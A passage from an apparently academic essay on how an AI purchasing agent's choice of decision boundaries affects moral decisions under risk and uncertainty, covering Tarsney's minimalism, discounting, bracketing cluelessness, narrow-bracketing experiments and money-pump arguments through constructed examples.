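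One physical movement can involve more than one simple choice. If the agent could kill both skiers with one bullet or shoot them separately, Tarsney counts two choices either way, because the agent controls each skier's fate independently. But if the only available shot would kill both, there is one choice and the agent is not allowed to fire, even though the skiers, the odds and the twenty people in danger are the same. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. On this view, the purchasing agent's permission to place two hundred slightly risky orders could depend on whether the vendor's software lets the agent remove single items from the basket.

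Tarsney accepts this result because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then, presumably, a thousand people may each run such a risk independently, although it is about 99.996 per cent likely that at least one innocent person will die. It seems that one person may also run all thousand risks over a lifetime, or at the same moment by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that triggers all the others. Suppose next that there is only the master button, then that the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the targets are certain to be innocent, and finally that the person knows their names. Anyone who accepts every step must accept that a person may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand.

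Tarsney would stop at the case where the separate buttons are removed. If he stopped earlier, at the case where one person runs all the risks over a lifetime, an agent could lose permission to take a risk just because it had used up its "moral risk budget". His choice has an awkward consequence for a vendor that must set a single policy for a thousand copies of an agent. Each copy makes its own choice, but the vendor has only the master button, so minimalism could forbid the vendor to adopt a policy that each copy, deciding for itself, would be permitted to follow.

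### Replacing the cut-off with expected value

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that an absolutist can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach develops the idea for a theory on which saving one life matters more than curing any number of mild headaches. In this theory, saving a life is worth 10 points, and the value of curing headaches rises with their number but never reaches 10. A donation that cures ten thousand headaches for certain might be worth 5 points, while a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth 0.1. The agent may then cure the headaches, although curing any number of them is worth less than saving a life for certain.

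This removes the cut-off, but the boundary still matters because the agent has to know which headaches to count. Suppose each donation to the headache charity adds half as much value as the last, with the first adding 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. An agent that counts its earlier donations will switch to the life-saving charity at the seventh, when curing more headaches would add only about 0.08 points, but an agent that starts counting afresh each time will never switch. The second agent will also value three headache donations at 15 points in total, which is more than a life and so undermines the priority that the theory was designed to protect.

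The 2019 paper left open whether to evaluate single acts or sequences, and Lee-Stronach tries to settle this in the thesis. He suggests evaluating acts together when the agent is deciding between claims that compete for the same resources, now or later. Neglect then accumulates when the agent repeatedly passes over the same person at risk of malaria, but starts again from zero when a different person is at risk each time. Lee-Stronach calls this only a sketch. Like the reply from Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, it makes the grouping of acts depend on whom they affect.

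### Ignoring small chances of wrongdoing

Some decision rules tell an agent to ignore any sufficiently improbable possibility. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it gives absolutists usable guidance, since they can ignore very small chances of violating a duty. But such a rule also has a cut-off, and the agent must decide how many acts to test against it at once.

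In a constructed example, the purchasing agent ignores any chance of serious wrongdoing below 1 per cent. It orders coffee from two hundred farms, and each farm has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of using forced labour. It also places two hundred orders for honey. No facts about the honey are in doubt, but the agent has 0.5 per cent credence in a theory on which taking honey from bees is a serious wrong.

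| Orders judged together | Chance of at least one wrong, coffee | Chance of at least one wrong, honey | Expected number of wrongs, either product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.9975% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.49% | 0.5% | 0.015 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.5% | 1 |

The agent ignores the risk of forced labour every time if it judges its coffee orders singly or in pairs, but has to consider it if it judges them in threes. Over all two hundred orders, the chance of at least one serious wrong is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

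Widening the boundary doesn't help with the honey, because all the orders share the same risk. The chance of wrongdoing stays at 0.5 per cent whether the agent places two hundred orders or ten thousand copies of it place two million, but if the theory is true, every order is wrong. The expected number of wrongs is the same as for the coffee. To treat the two products alike, the rule would have to depend on how much wrong the agent might do as well as how likely it is to do any.

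A rule that did so could give great influence to improbable theories with enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who is almost sure that a certain religion is false but has seen evidence that a charity reliably converts people to it. If the religion is true, each conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation. Under MEC, even a tiny credence in the religion could make giving to this charity better than a donation that would save a child's life. Discounting prevents this, but the agent would also ignore the theory about honey.

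Lee-Stronach discusses a similar problem for an official deciding whether to raise a speed limit. The chance of careless driving on weekdays is small enough to ignore, and so is the chance at weekends, but the chance over the whole week is not. He argues that the official's moral theory has to determine how to group the risks. If children are more exposed at weekends and fairness to them matters, the official should consider the weekend separately. If a danger is spread evenly over the whole population, as with a nuclear accident, the chance that it will happen at all may be what matters.

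### Repeated lotteries between theories

Small chances also add up when an agent uses lotteries to decide which theory to follow. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man called George in front of it, killing him. The agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing George and 90 per cent in one that forbids it because he has not waived his right against bodily harm. In the lottery version of their moral marketplace theory, the two theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so the agent has a 10 per cent chance of pushing George.

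If the agent faces a hundred such choices and holds a separate lottery for each, it will push ten people on average, and the chance that it pushes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997 per cent. Each push is a grave wrong if the majority theory is true, which the agent considers 90 per cent likely, so it has about a 90 per cent chance of committing at least one grave wrong. A single lottery for all hundred choices would give it a 10 per cent chance of pushing everyone and otherwise lead it to push nobody. The average would still be ten people, but the chance of committing at least one grave wrong would fall to 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. The two arrangements are equally good under a theory that counts only the expected number of killings, but a rule that limits the chance of committing any grave wrong could permit the single lottery and forbid the hundred separate ones.

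Under the theory's non-random version, the agent never pushes anyone, whether it considers one choice or all hundred, because not pushing is always more likely to win. This prevents risk from building up, but a moral theory with 49 per cent credence would also lose every such choice if it had nothing to trade, which fits poorly with the idea that influence should be proportional to credence. An agent could instead first remove any option that is too likely to be gravely wrong, then use the lottery for less serious disagreements. Pushing George would fail almost any such test, because it has a 90 per cent chance of violating someone's rights.

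### Harms too small to notice

Small effects can add up even when the agent is certain of everything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. Each turn makes no noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

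If unnoticeable changes count for nothing, each of these "harmless torturers" can truthfully claim to have harmed nobody. Parfit thought their acts are still wrong, because an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The alternative is to count every small increase in pain. If each turn of the switch adds a thousandth of the full harm, each torturer causes a thousand such increases, which add up to the full harm done to one victim, so on this view the boundary makes no difference.

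A purchasing agent could have the same problem if its designer told it to ignore any loss under a dollar to any one person. Suppose two thousand copies of the agent each negotiate a price that costs the same dairy farmer 50 cents. Every copy ignores the loss, but the farmer loses $1,000 in total. Adding up one copy's effects on the farmer wouldn't reveal the total, so the boundary would have to include all the copies that deal with her.

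### Offsetting a wrong with a benefit elsewhere

Adding up effects over many acts can also let an agent justify a harmful act with the benefits of a separate one. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the purchasing agent may carry out any plan whose total score is positive. Lying to a small supplier to escape a contract scores −5, and switching to better-treated hens scores +8. The lie fails on its own, but the two acts together pass with +3, although the agent could have made the switch without lying. An agent using MEC with a fixed scale wouldn't make this mistake, because it would compare all the combinations and choose the switch alone, for +8. The danger is greatest with rules that require only that a plan be good enough.

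Bargaining can also lead to offsetting, even though it does compare the combinations. Suppose the stakes are different for Jenny, who had to decide about a killing and a donation. The killing now gains 19 points on her utilitarian theory, and refraining from it gains 5 on her common-sense theory. Supporting the homeless gains 19 on the common-sense theory, and extinction-risk work gains 5 on the utilitarian one. If she considers the killing alone, she tosses a fair coin. If she considers both choices together, killing and supporting the homeless gains 19 on each theory, for a product of 361. The opposite combination has a product of 25, and the other two have products of zero, so Jenny kills for certain. In effect, the bargain makes up for the killing on the common-sense theory by giving money to homeless people, but the victim gets nothing.

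An absolutist will reply that a theory that values not killing at 5 points never contained a real prohibition. But treating a whole plan as one decision can weaken even a real prohibition. An agent that tried to minimise the number of lies in its whole plan would tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, which Tarsney thinks a prohibition on lying rules out.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that benefits can't make up for certain wrongs because the moral value of doing good can depend on not committing those wrongs. If someone tortures a child to make a whole society happy, the happiness gives the act little or no moral value. This argument also needs a fairly narrow boundary around each decision. If it applied to everything an agent did in a week, one serious wrong on Monday could cancel the value of helping anyone on Thursday, and the agent would have little reason left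 to do good. The argument is more plausible when the wrong itself brings about the good.

These cases are a reason to check each act against the prohibitions separately, even if the agent also adds up small risks and harms over a longer period. The two checks are compatible as long as the agent never uses a good total to excuse an act that fails on its own. The check on the total can then only forbid additional acts, but it can forbid too many. For example, a limit on the total chance of harming anyone would forbid the doctor with thirty patients from giving each of them the drug most likely to cure them.

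## Incomparable options and leaving considerations out

An agent can't apply a limit on its chance of doing wrong if it can't say what that chance is. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to name an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers think a reasonable person's belief may instead cover a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent. They model such a belief as a set of probability functions.

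With beliefs like these, one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability function in the set, and higher on at least one. If some functions favour the first option and others favour the second, the two are incomparable. A rule called maximality permits any option unless another available option is better. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with five other rules for such beliefs. Incomparable options aren't equally good, because adding a small bonus to one of two equally good options would make it better, but adding one to an incomparable option usually leaves the two incomparable.

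### Two offers that are clear only together

In this constructed case, two egg farms each offer the purchasing agent a contract, and each contract would improve hens' lives by 1 point. The first farm would also turn a pasture into woodland, and the second would turn an equal area of woodland into pasture. The agent can't tell whether pasture or woodland is better for wild animals over the coming century. Let X be the effect of the first change on wild animals, so the effect of the second is −X. The expectation of X could be anywhere from −10 to 10.

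| Plan | Hens | Wild animals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First contract only | 1 | X | −9 to 11 |
| Second contract only | 1 | −X | −9 to 11 |
| Accept both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each contract alone is incomparable with refusing it, so an agent that judges them one at a time is permitted to refuse both. Accepting both is worth 2 whatever X turns out to be, so an agent that judges them together is not permitted to refuse both. It may still accept just one, since 1 + X is more than 2 if X is more than 1.

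The contracts are separable, the scale is fixed and the agent's beliefs don't change, so the earlier proof that boundaries make no difference applies to each probability function taken by itself. The first contract is worth accepting if the expectation of X is above −1, and the second if it is below 1, so at least one is worth accepting whatever the expectation is. The proof doesn't extend to maximality, which lets the agent refuse the first contract as if the expectation were −10 and the second as if it were 10.

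Elga uses a case of this kind to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 10 to 80 per cent may refuse each bet, even though taking both guarantees $5. Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both and rejects them all. The person could bet as if the chance were 45 per cent, the midpoint of the range, but it seems odd to require exact betting odds if no exact probability is reasonable. Refusing the first bet could narrow the range to 60 to 80 per cent, but then the person would have to change their mind about the weather because of their own choice.

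The person could also plan to accept the second bet after refusing the first. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused the first bet, the second gives her the same possible payoffs as it would if the first had never been offered. If she could reasonably refuse the second bet when it was the only one offered, it is hard to see why she can't also refuse it after refusing the first.

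This makes the problem harder to fix than the one with the two coffee cooperatives, where remembering Monday's order was enough. An agent that has refused the first egg contract can no longer get the sure 2 points, and remembering the refusal doesn't make the second contract better. The agent has to consider both contracts before it answers the first offer. Some rules make an agent look ahead in this way. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against an agent that foresees both bets and maximises its lowest expected value. Such an agent knows that if it accepts the first bet it will also accept the second, which guarantees it $5, and that if it refuses the first it will also refuse the second. It therefore accepts both. But this rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

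Michael St Jules makes a similar suggestion in the comments on Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), a summary and defence of Elga's paper. He would accept the first bet because that rules out refusing both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. These replies may show that such an agent can be rational, but the ones that depend on foresight don't help when the agent doesn't expect the second offer.

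### Setting aside what the agent can't judge

Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé propose a different response, called bracketing, in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They propose that the agent should set aside the effects it can't judge and decide based on the rest.

In one example, a donor chooses between a charity that provides malaria nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 points to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 point to a sick child. But saving lives could also affect population growth, and therefore the chance that resources run out, which would be very bad for future generations. In the example, the expected total is 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so the two are incomparable. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are better, with 10 points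 against 1.

The theory needs a list of the places where value lies, which Kollin and colleagues call beneficiaries. These could be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. There are two versions:

- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each beneficiary separately. The agent sets aside every beneficiary for whom the two options are incomparable, then adds up the effects on the others.
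- **Top-down bracketing** considers groups. A bracket-set is any group of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, the agent can compare the two options. It is maximal if adding anyone else would make the options incomparable. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

In the charity case, both versions keep the two children and set aside future generations. They differ in the next case, where, for all the agent knows, an event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Each cell lists three people's scores in order.

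| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B totals 20 either way, and A totals 11. But the first person is the only one for whom the agent can compare the options, so bottom-up bracketing chooses A. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the comparison is clear for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because they want a theory that agrees with ordinary consequentialism whenever consequentialism gives a clear answer.

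*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other choice. The first person could complain about B, while neither of the others could complain about either option, given what the agent knows. The paper argues that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, the agent should work out which option, if either, offers each person better prospects before adding anything up. The drawback is that the agent knowingly chooses the lower total. Bottom-up bracketing judges people separately, much as a narrow decision boundary judges choices separately, so both miss uncertainties that cancel out.

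Top-down bracketing has a similar problem when the beneficiaries are divided into groups. Kollin and colleagues add a fourth person to the case, who gets 1 from A and 0 from B. Top-down bracketing then favours A for the first two people as a group and for the last two, but it favours B for all four, by 20 to 12. They think this is justified, because the second and third people together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone. But two copies of an agent, each responsible for one of these pairs, would both recommend the option that is worse overall.

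### Cycles

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In another of the paper's cases, the probability of the event again ranges from 0 to 1.

| Option | First person | Second person if the event happens | Second person if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, or B with C, it sets aside the second person, so A beats B and B beats C. When it compares C with A, C is clearly better for the second person and has the higher total, so C beats A.

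Kollin and colleagues use a rule called Uncoveredness to choose from such a circle. The rule excludes an option only if some other option beats it and beats everything it beats. Here it excludes none of the three options.

A circular ranking can also lead an agent into bad trades. Suppose the agent holds A and can either trade it now for a slightly worse version of A or wait. If it waits, it will be offered B in exchange for A and, if it declines, C in exchange for A. An agent that reasons backwards from the last offer expects to end up with B if it waits. It ranks even the worse version of A above B, so it accepts the worse version, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

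To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues add a version for sequences of choices. The agent first compares whole plans, counting every consideration, and discards any plan that at some point is clearly worse than another plan still open to it. It then uses top-down bracketing to choose among the remaining plans. In the trading example, this rules out the worse version of A, and the agent ends up with B.

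### Two offers that are bad only together

An agent that uses either version of bracketing accepts both egg contracts, even when it judges them one at a time, because it sets aside the effects on wild animals each time and the hens benefit. The same reasoning goes wrong in a slightly different example.

Suppose that clearing the woodland for the second contract would also kill animals there, a harm of 10 points. The contract's effect on wild animals is now −X − 10. Suppose too that the expectation of X could be anywhere from −20 to 20, and that the agent counts all the wild animals as one beneficiary.

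| Plan | Hens | Wild animals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First contract only | 1 | X | −19 to 21 |
| Second contract only | 1 | −X − 10 | −29 to 11 |
| Accept both | 2 | −10 | −8 |

When the agent considers each contract alone, the effect on wild animals could be good or bad, so it sets that effect aside and accepts the contract for the sake of the hens. Together, the contracts lose 8 points for certain. An agent with an exact expectation for X would never accept both, because the first is worth accepting only if that expectation is above −1 and the second only if it is below −9. Setting an effect aside has the same result as treating its expected value as zero, which means an expected X of 0 for the first contract and −10 for the second.

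Treating the two contracts as one decision isn't enough to fix this. Bracketing ranks accepting one contract above accepting neither, because the hens gain. It ranks accepting both above accepting one, because more hens gain and the further effect on wild animals is again unclear. But it ranks accepting neither above accepting both, because the effect on wild animals is clear in that comparison. These rankings form another circle, and Uncoveredness permits all four plans, including the one that loses 8 points.

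The version for sequences fixes this problem, provided that both contracts belong to the same sequence. Accepting both is clearly worse than refusing both, so the agent rules out accepting both before it sets any considerations aside. Of the remaining plans, accepting either contract alone is better than accepting neither, and the two contracts rank equally. The agent therefore accepts exactly one. If it has already accepted the first, it must refuse the second, even though it would have accepted the second if that had been the only offer. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their version sometimes goes against the bracketing ranking in this way, but they argue that clear comparisons with nothing set aside should take priority.

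The agent loses this protection if it doesn't foresee the second contract. Once it has signed the first, it can no longer refuse both, so it decides only whether to add the second. That would change the total by between −29 and 11, so the agent sets aside the wild animals, accepts, and ends up with the losing pair. A purchasing agent that starts a new sequence with every order would do this routinely. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that their version is the best, and they expect difficulties when an agent could gather information that would change which effects it can judge.

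### Setting aside whole moral views

An agent can have the same trouble comparing options when it is uncertain about morality. In another constructed case, it has credence 0.6 in a view that counts every effect to the end of time, and 0.4 in a view that counts only the hens affected now. On the first view, humane eggs score anywhere from −20 to 20 compared with cheap ones. On the second, they score 5. The difference in expected choiceworthiness is therefore between 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 5 = −10 and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, expected choiceworthiness doesn't rank either option above the other, even though the second view favors humane eggs.

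DiGiovanni's extension, metanormative bracketing, deals with this by setting aside whole normative views instead of beneficiaries. Impartial Partially explains that a bracket-set is now a group of views whose combined verdict makes the options comparable, and the agent looks for the largest such groups. Here the only bracket-set is the view about hens, so the agent buys humane eggs, and would do so even if its credence in that view were only 0.01. DiGiovanni justifies this by arguing that a view on which two options are incomparable gives no grounds for objecting to either choice, so it shouldn't count for or against them.

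Impartial Partially replies that this reasoning supports a bottom-up version. If a view that gives no verdict provides no grounds for complaint, the agent should set it aside even when combining it with another view would give a clear result. But suppose two equally credible views score an option at 2 + X and 1 − X, where the expectation of X is somewhere between −10 and 10. Neither view gives a verdict alone, but X cancels when they are averaged, leaving exactly 1.5. Bottom-up bracketing would ignore this average, and so lose the same kind of information that the agent missed when it judged the first pair of contracts separately.

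Metanormative bracketing also has this problem with the second pair of contracts. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in a view on which only hens matter and 0.5 in one on which only wild animals matter, with both on the same scale. It still accepts each contract when judging them separately, because the view about wild animals doesn't settle whether to accept either one. Together, the contracts have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4. Accepting both isn't a dominated plan, because the pair is good on the view about hens. But both views have clear implications for the pair, and the agent never evaluated the two contracts together. An agent could borrow the fix for sequences and discard any plan that is clearly worse when all its views count, but it would still have to know which choices belong to the sequence.

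### Dividing up beneficiaries and views

Bracketing also depends on how the agent divides up what it might set aside. In the second pair of contracts, the agent counted all the wild animals as one beneficiary. If it instead separates the animals that the clearing would kill from those that would live there later, the second contract now brings a clear gain of 1 and a clear loss of 10, and the agent sets aside only the effect −X. It then refuses this contract even when judging it alone, so it never accepts the losing pair.

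Using individual people as the units causes trouble when the agent's choices affect who will exist. Clifton, quoted in Impartial Partially, points out that the happy people who would exist only under one option form a group that favours it, while a different group favours the other. An agent using top-down bracketing may then have no verdict. Using regions of space and time instead avoids some of these conflicts, but Clifton admits that such regions don't seem to matter morally. Impartial Partially prefers to keep people as the units and accept that some comparisons will have no answer.

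Moral views are also hard to count. In a final hypothetical case, an agent has credence 0.4 in a view about hen welfare and 0.6 in environmental ethics, which combines two equally weighted concerns. A free-range farm scores 3 on the hen welfare view. Within environmental ethics, it scores −6 for its effect on the local landscape and anywhere from −20 to 20 for distant ecological effects.

If the agent counts environmental ethics as one view, that view's score is the average of its two concerns and lies between −13 and 7. The agent sets the view aside and buys from the farm, because the remaining total is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If it counts the concerns as two views with credence 0.3 each, it sets aside only the second and refuses to buy, because the total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × (−6) = −0.6. The approach called "my favourite theory" has a similar weakness. The agent in this example makes only one purchase,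 so the two ways of counting views would disagree wherever the boundaries between decisions were drawn.

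## How an agent that decides piece by piece can be exploited

The agent that signs both egg contracts accepts a certain loss because it can't judge what either contract does to wild animals. People also accept certain losses when they know all the odds. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave subjects two choices on one sheet of paper, and Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in pounds. Each subject chose between A and B, and also between C and D, knowing that both results would count:

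- A: a sure gain of £2.40
- B: a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10, and otherwise nothing
- C: a sure loss of £7.50
- D: a 75 per cent chance of losing £10, and otherwise nothing

Many people take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss, so they choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.50. B and C therefore leave a person ten pence better off whether they win or lose, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D.

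| Setting | Share choosing A with D |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% |
| Laboratory, hypothetical stakes 100 times larger | 54% |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% |
| Laboratory, small real stakes, one choice among the four combinations | 0% |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes, one choice among the four combinations | 6% |

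With large hypothetical stakes, about 60 per cent of subjects chose the dominated pair. Almost nobody did when the experimenters added up the combinations for them, so most of these subjects had not put the two choices together. But with another pair of gambles in the survey, 29 per cent still chose the dominated combination when they could see it as a single option, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for that.

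This kind of experiment detects a narrow bracketer only if their taste for risk leads them to choose A and D. Ellis and Freeman avoided the problem by repeating the same part in several decisions. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice in that part every time, while a broad bracketer should adjust it to the other parts of the decision. The setting where subjects divided tokens between two strangers involved no risk. Splitting each lot evenly wasted money there, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben. In one decision, it gave the strangers $13 and $14 when $14 each was possible.

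In a 2020 draft, Ellis and Freeman report that only 12 of the 102 subjects in this setting came within one token of avoiding such waste in both two-part decisions. In the published paper, only 6 per cent of subjects across all three settings fall between narrow and broad bracketing. This suggests that people who don't fully combine their choices mostly don't combine them at all, as if they were following a rule of thumb.

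### Which attitudes to risk are safe

Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that this problem isn't limited to people who avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses. Their theorem uses the risk premium, the gap between a gamble's average prize and the sure sum a person finds equally good. Suppose that adding a fixed amount to every prize changes someone's risk premium by more than some sum δ. Then there is a pair of independent choices, each between a gamble and a sure payment, that leaves this person worse off if they judge each choice alone. They end up with a gamble when they could have had the same gamble plus δ.

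In a constructed example, an agent values each sum at its square root. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth the same to it as a sure 25. The gamble pays 50 on average, so the agent's risk premium, the gap between those two figures, is 25. An even chance of 300 or 400 is worth about 348.2 to it, so the premium falls to about 1.8. The agent will take a sure 26 over the first gamble, but will take the second gamble over a sure 348. These two choices give it a total of 326 or 426, with even odds. The opposite choices would have given it 348 or 448, also with even odds, which is 22 more in either case. The agent ends up worse off because it gives up 24 on average to avoid the first gamble but won't give up 2 to avoid the second, which has the same spread.

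The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose risk premium stays the same however much one adds to every prize. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and an expected-utility maximiser who has it never chooses a dominated pair if the gambles are independent. Most economists agree that it isn't the best description of people's attitudes to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from their survey that a typical respondent could give up about $183 in a single pair of choices with sums between −$1,550 and $2,500.

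Considering the total as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider agents who give some weight to the total and the rest to each choice's result on its own. Unless the agent's risk aversion is constant, some pair of choices will lead it to a dominated combination, however little weight it gives to the separate results. Suppose the square-root agent puts 90 per cent of the weight on the total, and the first sure payment is 43 instead of 26. Of the four combinations, it still prefers the sure 43 with the second gamble. That gives it 343 or 443, when another combination would have given it 348 or 448.

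These numbers could also be moral scores, with two equally credible theories in place of two equally likely prizes. The agent takes an option that scores 26 on both theories over one that scores 0 and 100, then takes one that scores 300 and 400 over one that scores 348 on both. Its totals are 326 and 426, while the opposite choices would have given it 348 and 448. This is worse than the monetary case, where the gambles were independent and the agent could still have done better than the opposite choices by luck. Here the same theory determines both results, so the agent is 22 points worse off whichever theory is true.

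Constant risk aversion doesn't protect an agent either. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which implies that any narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral can end up with a dominated combination if the gambles are correlated. Moral risks are correlated whenever one theory bears on several choices. The cautious purchasing agent chose a dominated plan in this way when it turned down two bold orders. The theorem about independent gambles doesn't cover that agent, because its rule, r(p) = p², gives a gamble the same risk premium whatever constant one adds to the prizes. MEC on a fixed scale is safe because it is neutral toward moral risk.

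### Three contracts

An agent can get into the same trouble without any attitude to risk. In this constructed case, a broker offers the purchasing agent three supply contracts, one after another. The agent finds three moral theories equally credible. Each contract gains one point on two of the theories and loses three points on the other.

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
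| Contract 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Contract 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Contract 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the agent holds a separate vote on each contract, signing wins two to one every time. It signs all three and ends up at −1 on every theory, when it could have stayed at 0 by refusing them all.

Equalising the theories' ranges within each contract has the same result, because it turns each yes-or-no choice into a credence-weighted vote. An agent using MEC with the unadjusted scores gets (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, for each contract, so it refuses each one even when considering it alone. With some other fixed exchange rate it might sign one or two, but never all three, because MEC on a fixed scale can't select a dominated plan.

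The broker can turn this into a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes the basic version, in which an agent makes a series of trades, each of which it prefers, and ends up with what it had at the start, minus a fee. Here the broker waits until the agent has signed all three contracts, then offers to cancel them all for a fee that lowers the agent's score by half a point on every theory. Paying is better on all three theories, since −0.5 is better than −1. The agent now has no contracts, is half a point worse off than at the start, and is ready to sign contract 1 again.

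To set this up, the broker needs to know which contracts each theory favors and to have some control over the stakes. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that a voting method guarantees an undominated result only if the result always matches at least one voter's complete list of answers. If it matches nobody's list, every voter has lost on at least one proposal, and if they all care far more about the proposals they lost than about the rest, they would all prefer the opposite result on every proposal. So a broker can look for a set of contracts that no theory supports in full, then raise the stakes for each theory on the contract it dislikes.

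The paper also shows that no method gives this guarantee if it treats the voters equally and decides every proposal separately by the same rule, except when there are exactly two proposals and an odd number of voters, where majority voting works. For example, suppose an agent finds two theories equally credible and signs a contract whenever their votes are tied. If one contract scores +1 on the first theory and −3 on the second, and another scores −3 on the first and +1 on the second, the agent signs both and ends up at −2 on each theory.

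### Rare exploiters and good memories

The agent can lose this way even if nobody intends it. Three suppliers who have never heard of one another could offer the same three contracts in the same week. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that if someone faces enough varied decisions, one bad pair among them is enough to make the whole combination a dominated one. They don't claim that brokers like this exist, and they say they haven't studied whether such situations arise naturally or whether anyone would have the wish and the ability to create them.

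Because exploiters are rare, a designer should spend less on preventing them. A loss of ten pence a year doesn't justify much engineering. But the total loss from narrow bracketing may still be large, because most of it doesn't come from dominated choices. As Rabin and Weizsäcker note, people usually lose something by judging choices separately even when the result isn't dominated.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* gives another reply, that these arguments rely on an unrealistic agent that ignores what it has already done. Memory would have helped with the two coffee cooperatives, because the fairness theory's score for Thursday's order depended on where Monday's order went. It doesn't help with the broker, because the three contracts are separable. Having signed contract 1 doesn't change any theory's score for contract 2 or 3, so an agent with perfect recall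 would vote as before.

The agent would need a rule for using its memory, such as refusing any step that would leave it worse off on every theory than some plan it could have followed. It would then sign contracts 1 and 2, which put it at +2, −2 and −2, and refuse contract 3, which would take it to −1 on every theory when it could have had 0. This avoids the certain loss, but the broker can now choose which theory the agent follows by changing the order of the contracts. The agent comes out ahead on the first theory only because the contract that loses on that theory came last. If contract 1 had come last, the agent would have come out ahead on the third theory instead.

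### Settling the whole plan first

If the agent knows that all three contracts are coming, it can compare the eight possible plans before it answers the first offer. Equalising ranges over whole plans leads it to refuse everything, and so does the Borda count. (A vote for the single best plan does less well. It produces a three-way tie between plans that each score 2 on one theory and −2 on the other two.)

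The agent then has to stick to its plan, and it is tempted to abandon it as soon as it is offered the first contract, because two of the three theories still favour signing. Philosophers distinguish two ways of handling this. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and makes the best choice it can now, given that prediction. It usually does this by backward induction, reasoning from the last choice back to the first. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it considered a later choice in isolation.

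This agent can be exploited even if it is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees its own later choices. It knows that it will sign contract 3 whatever happens first, because two of the three theories will favour signing, and that it will sign contract 2 for the same reason. So if it signs contract 1, it will end up at −1 on every theory, and if it refuses, it will end up at −2, −2 and +2. Signing is better on the first two theories, so it signs.

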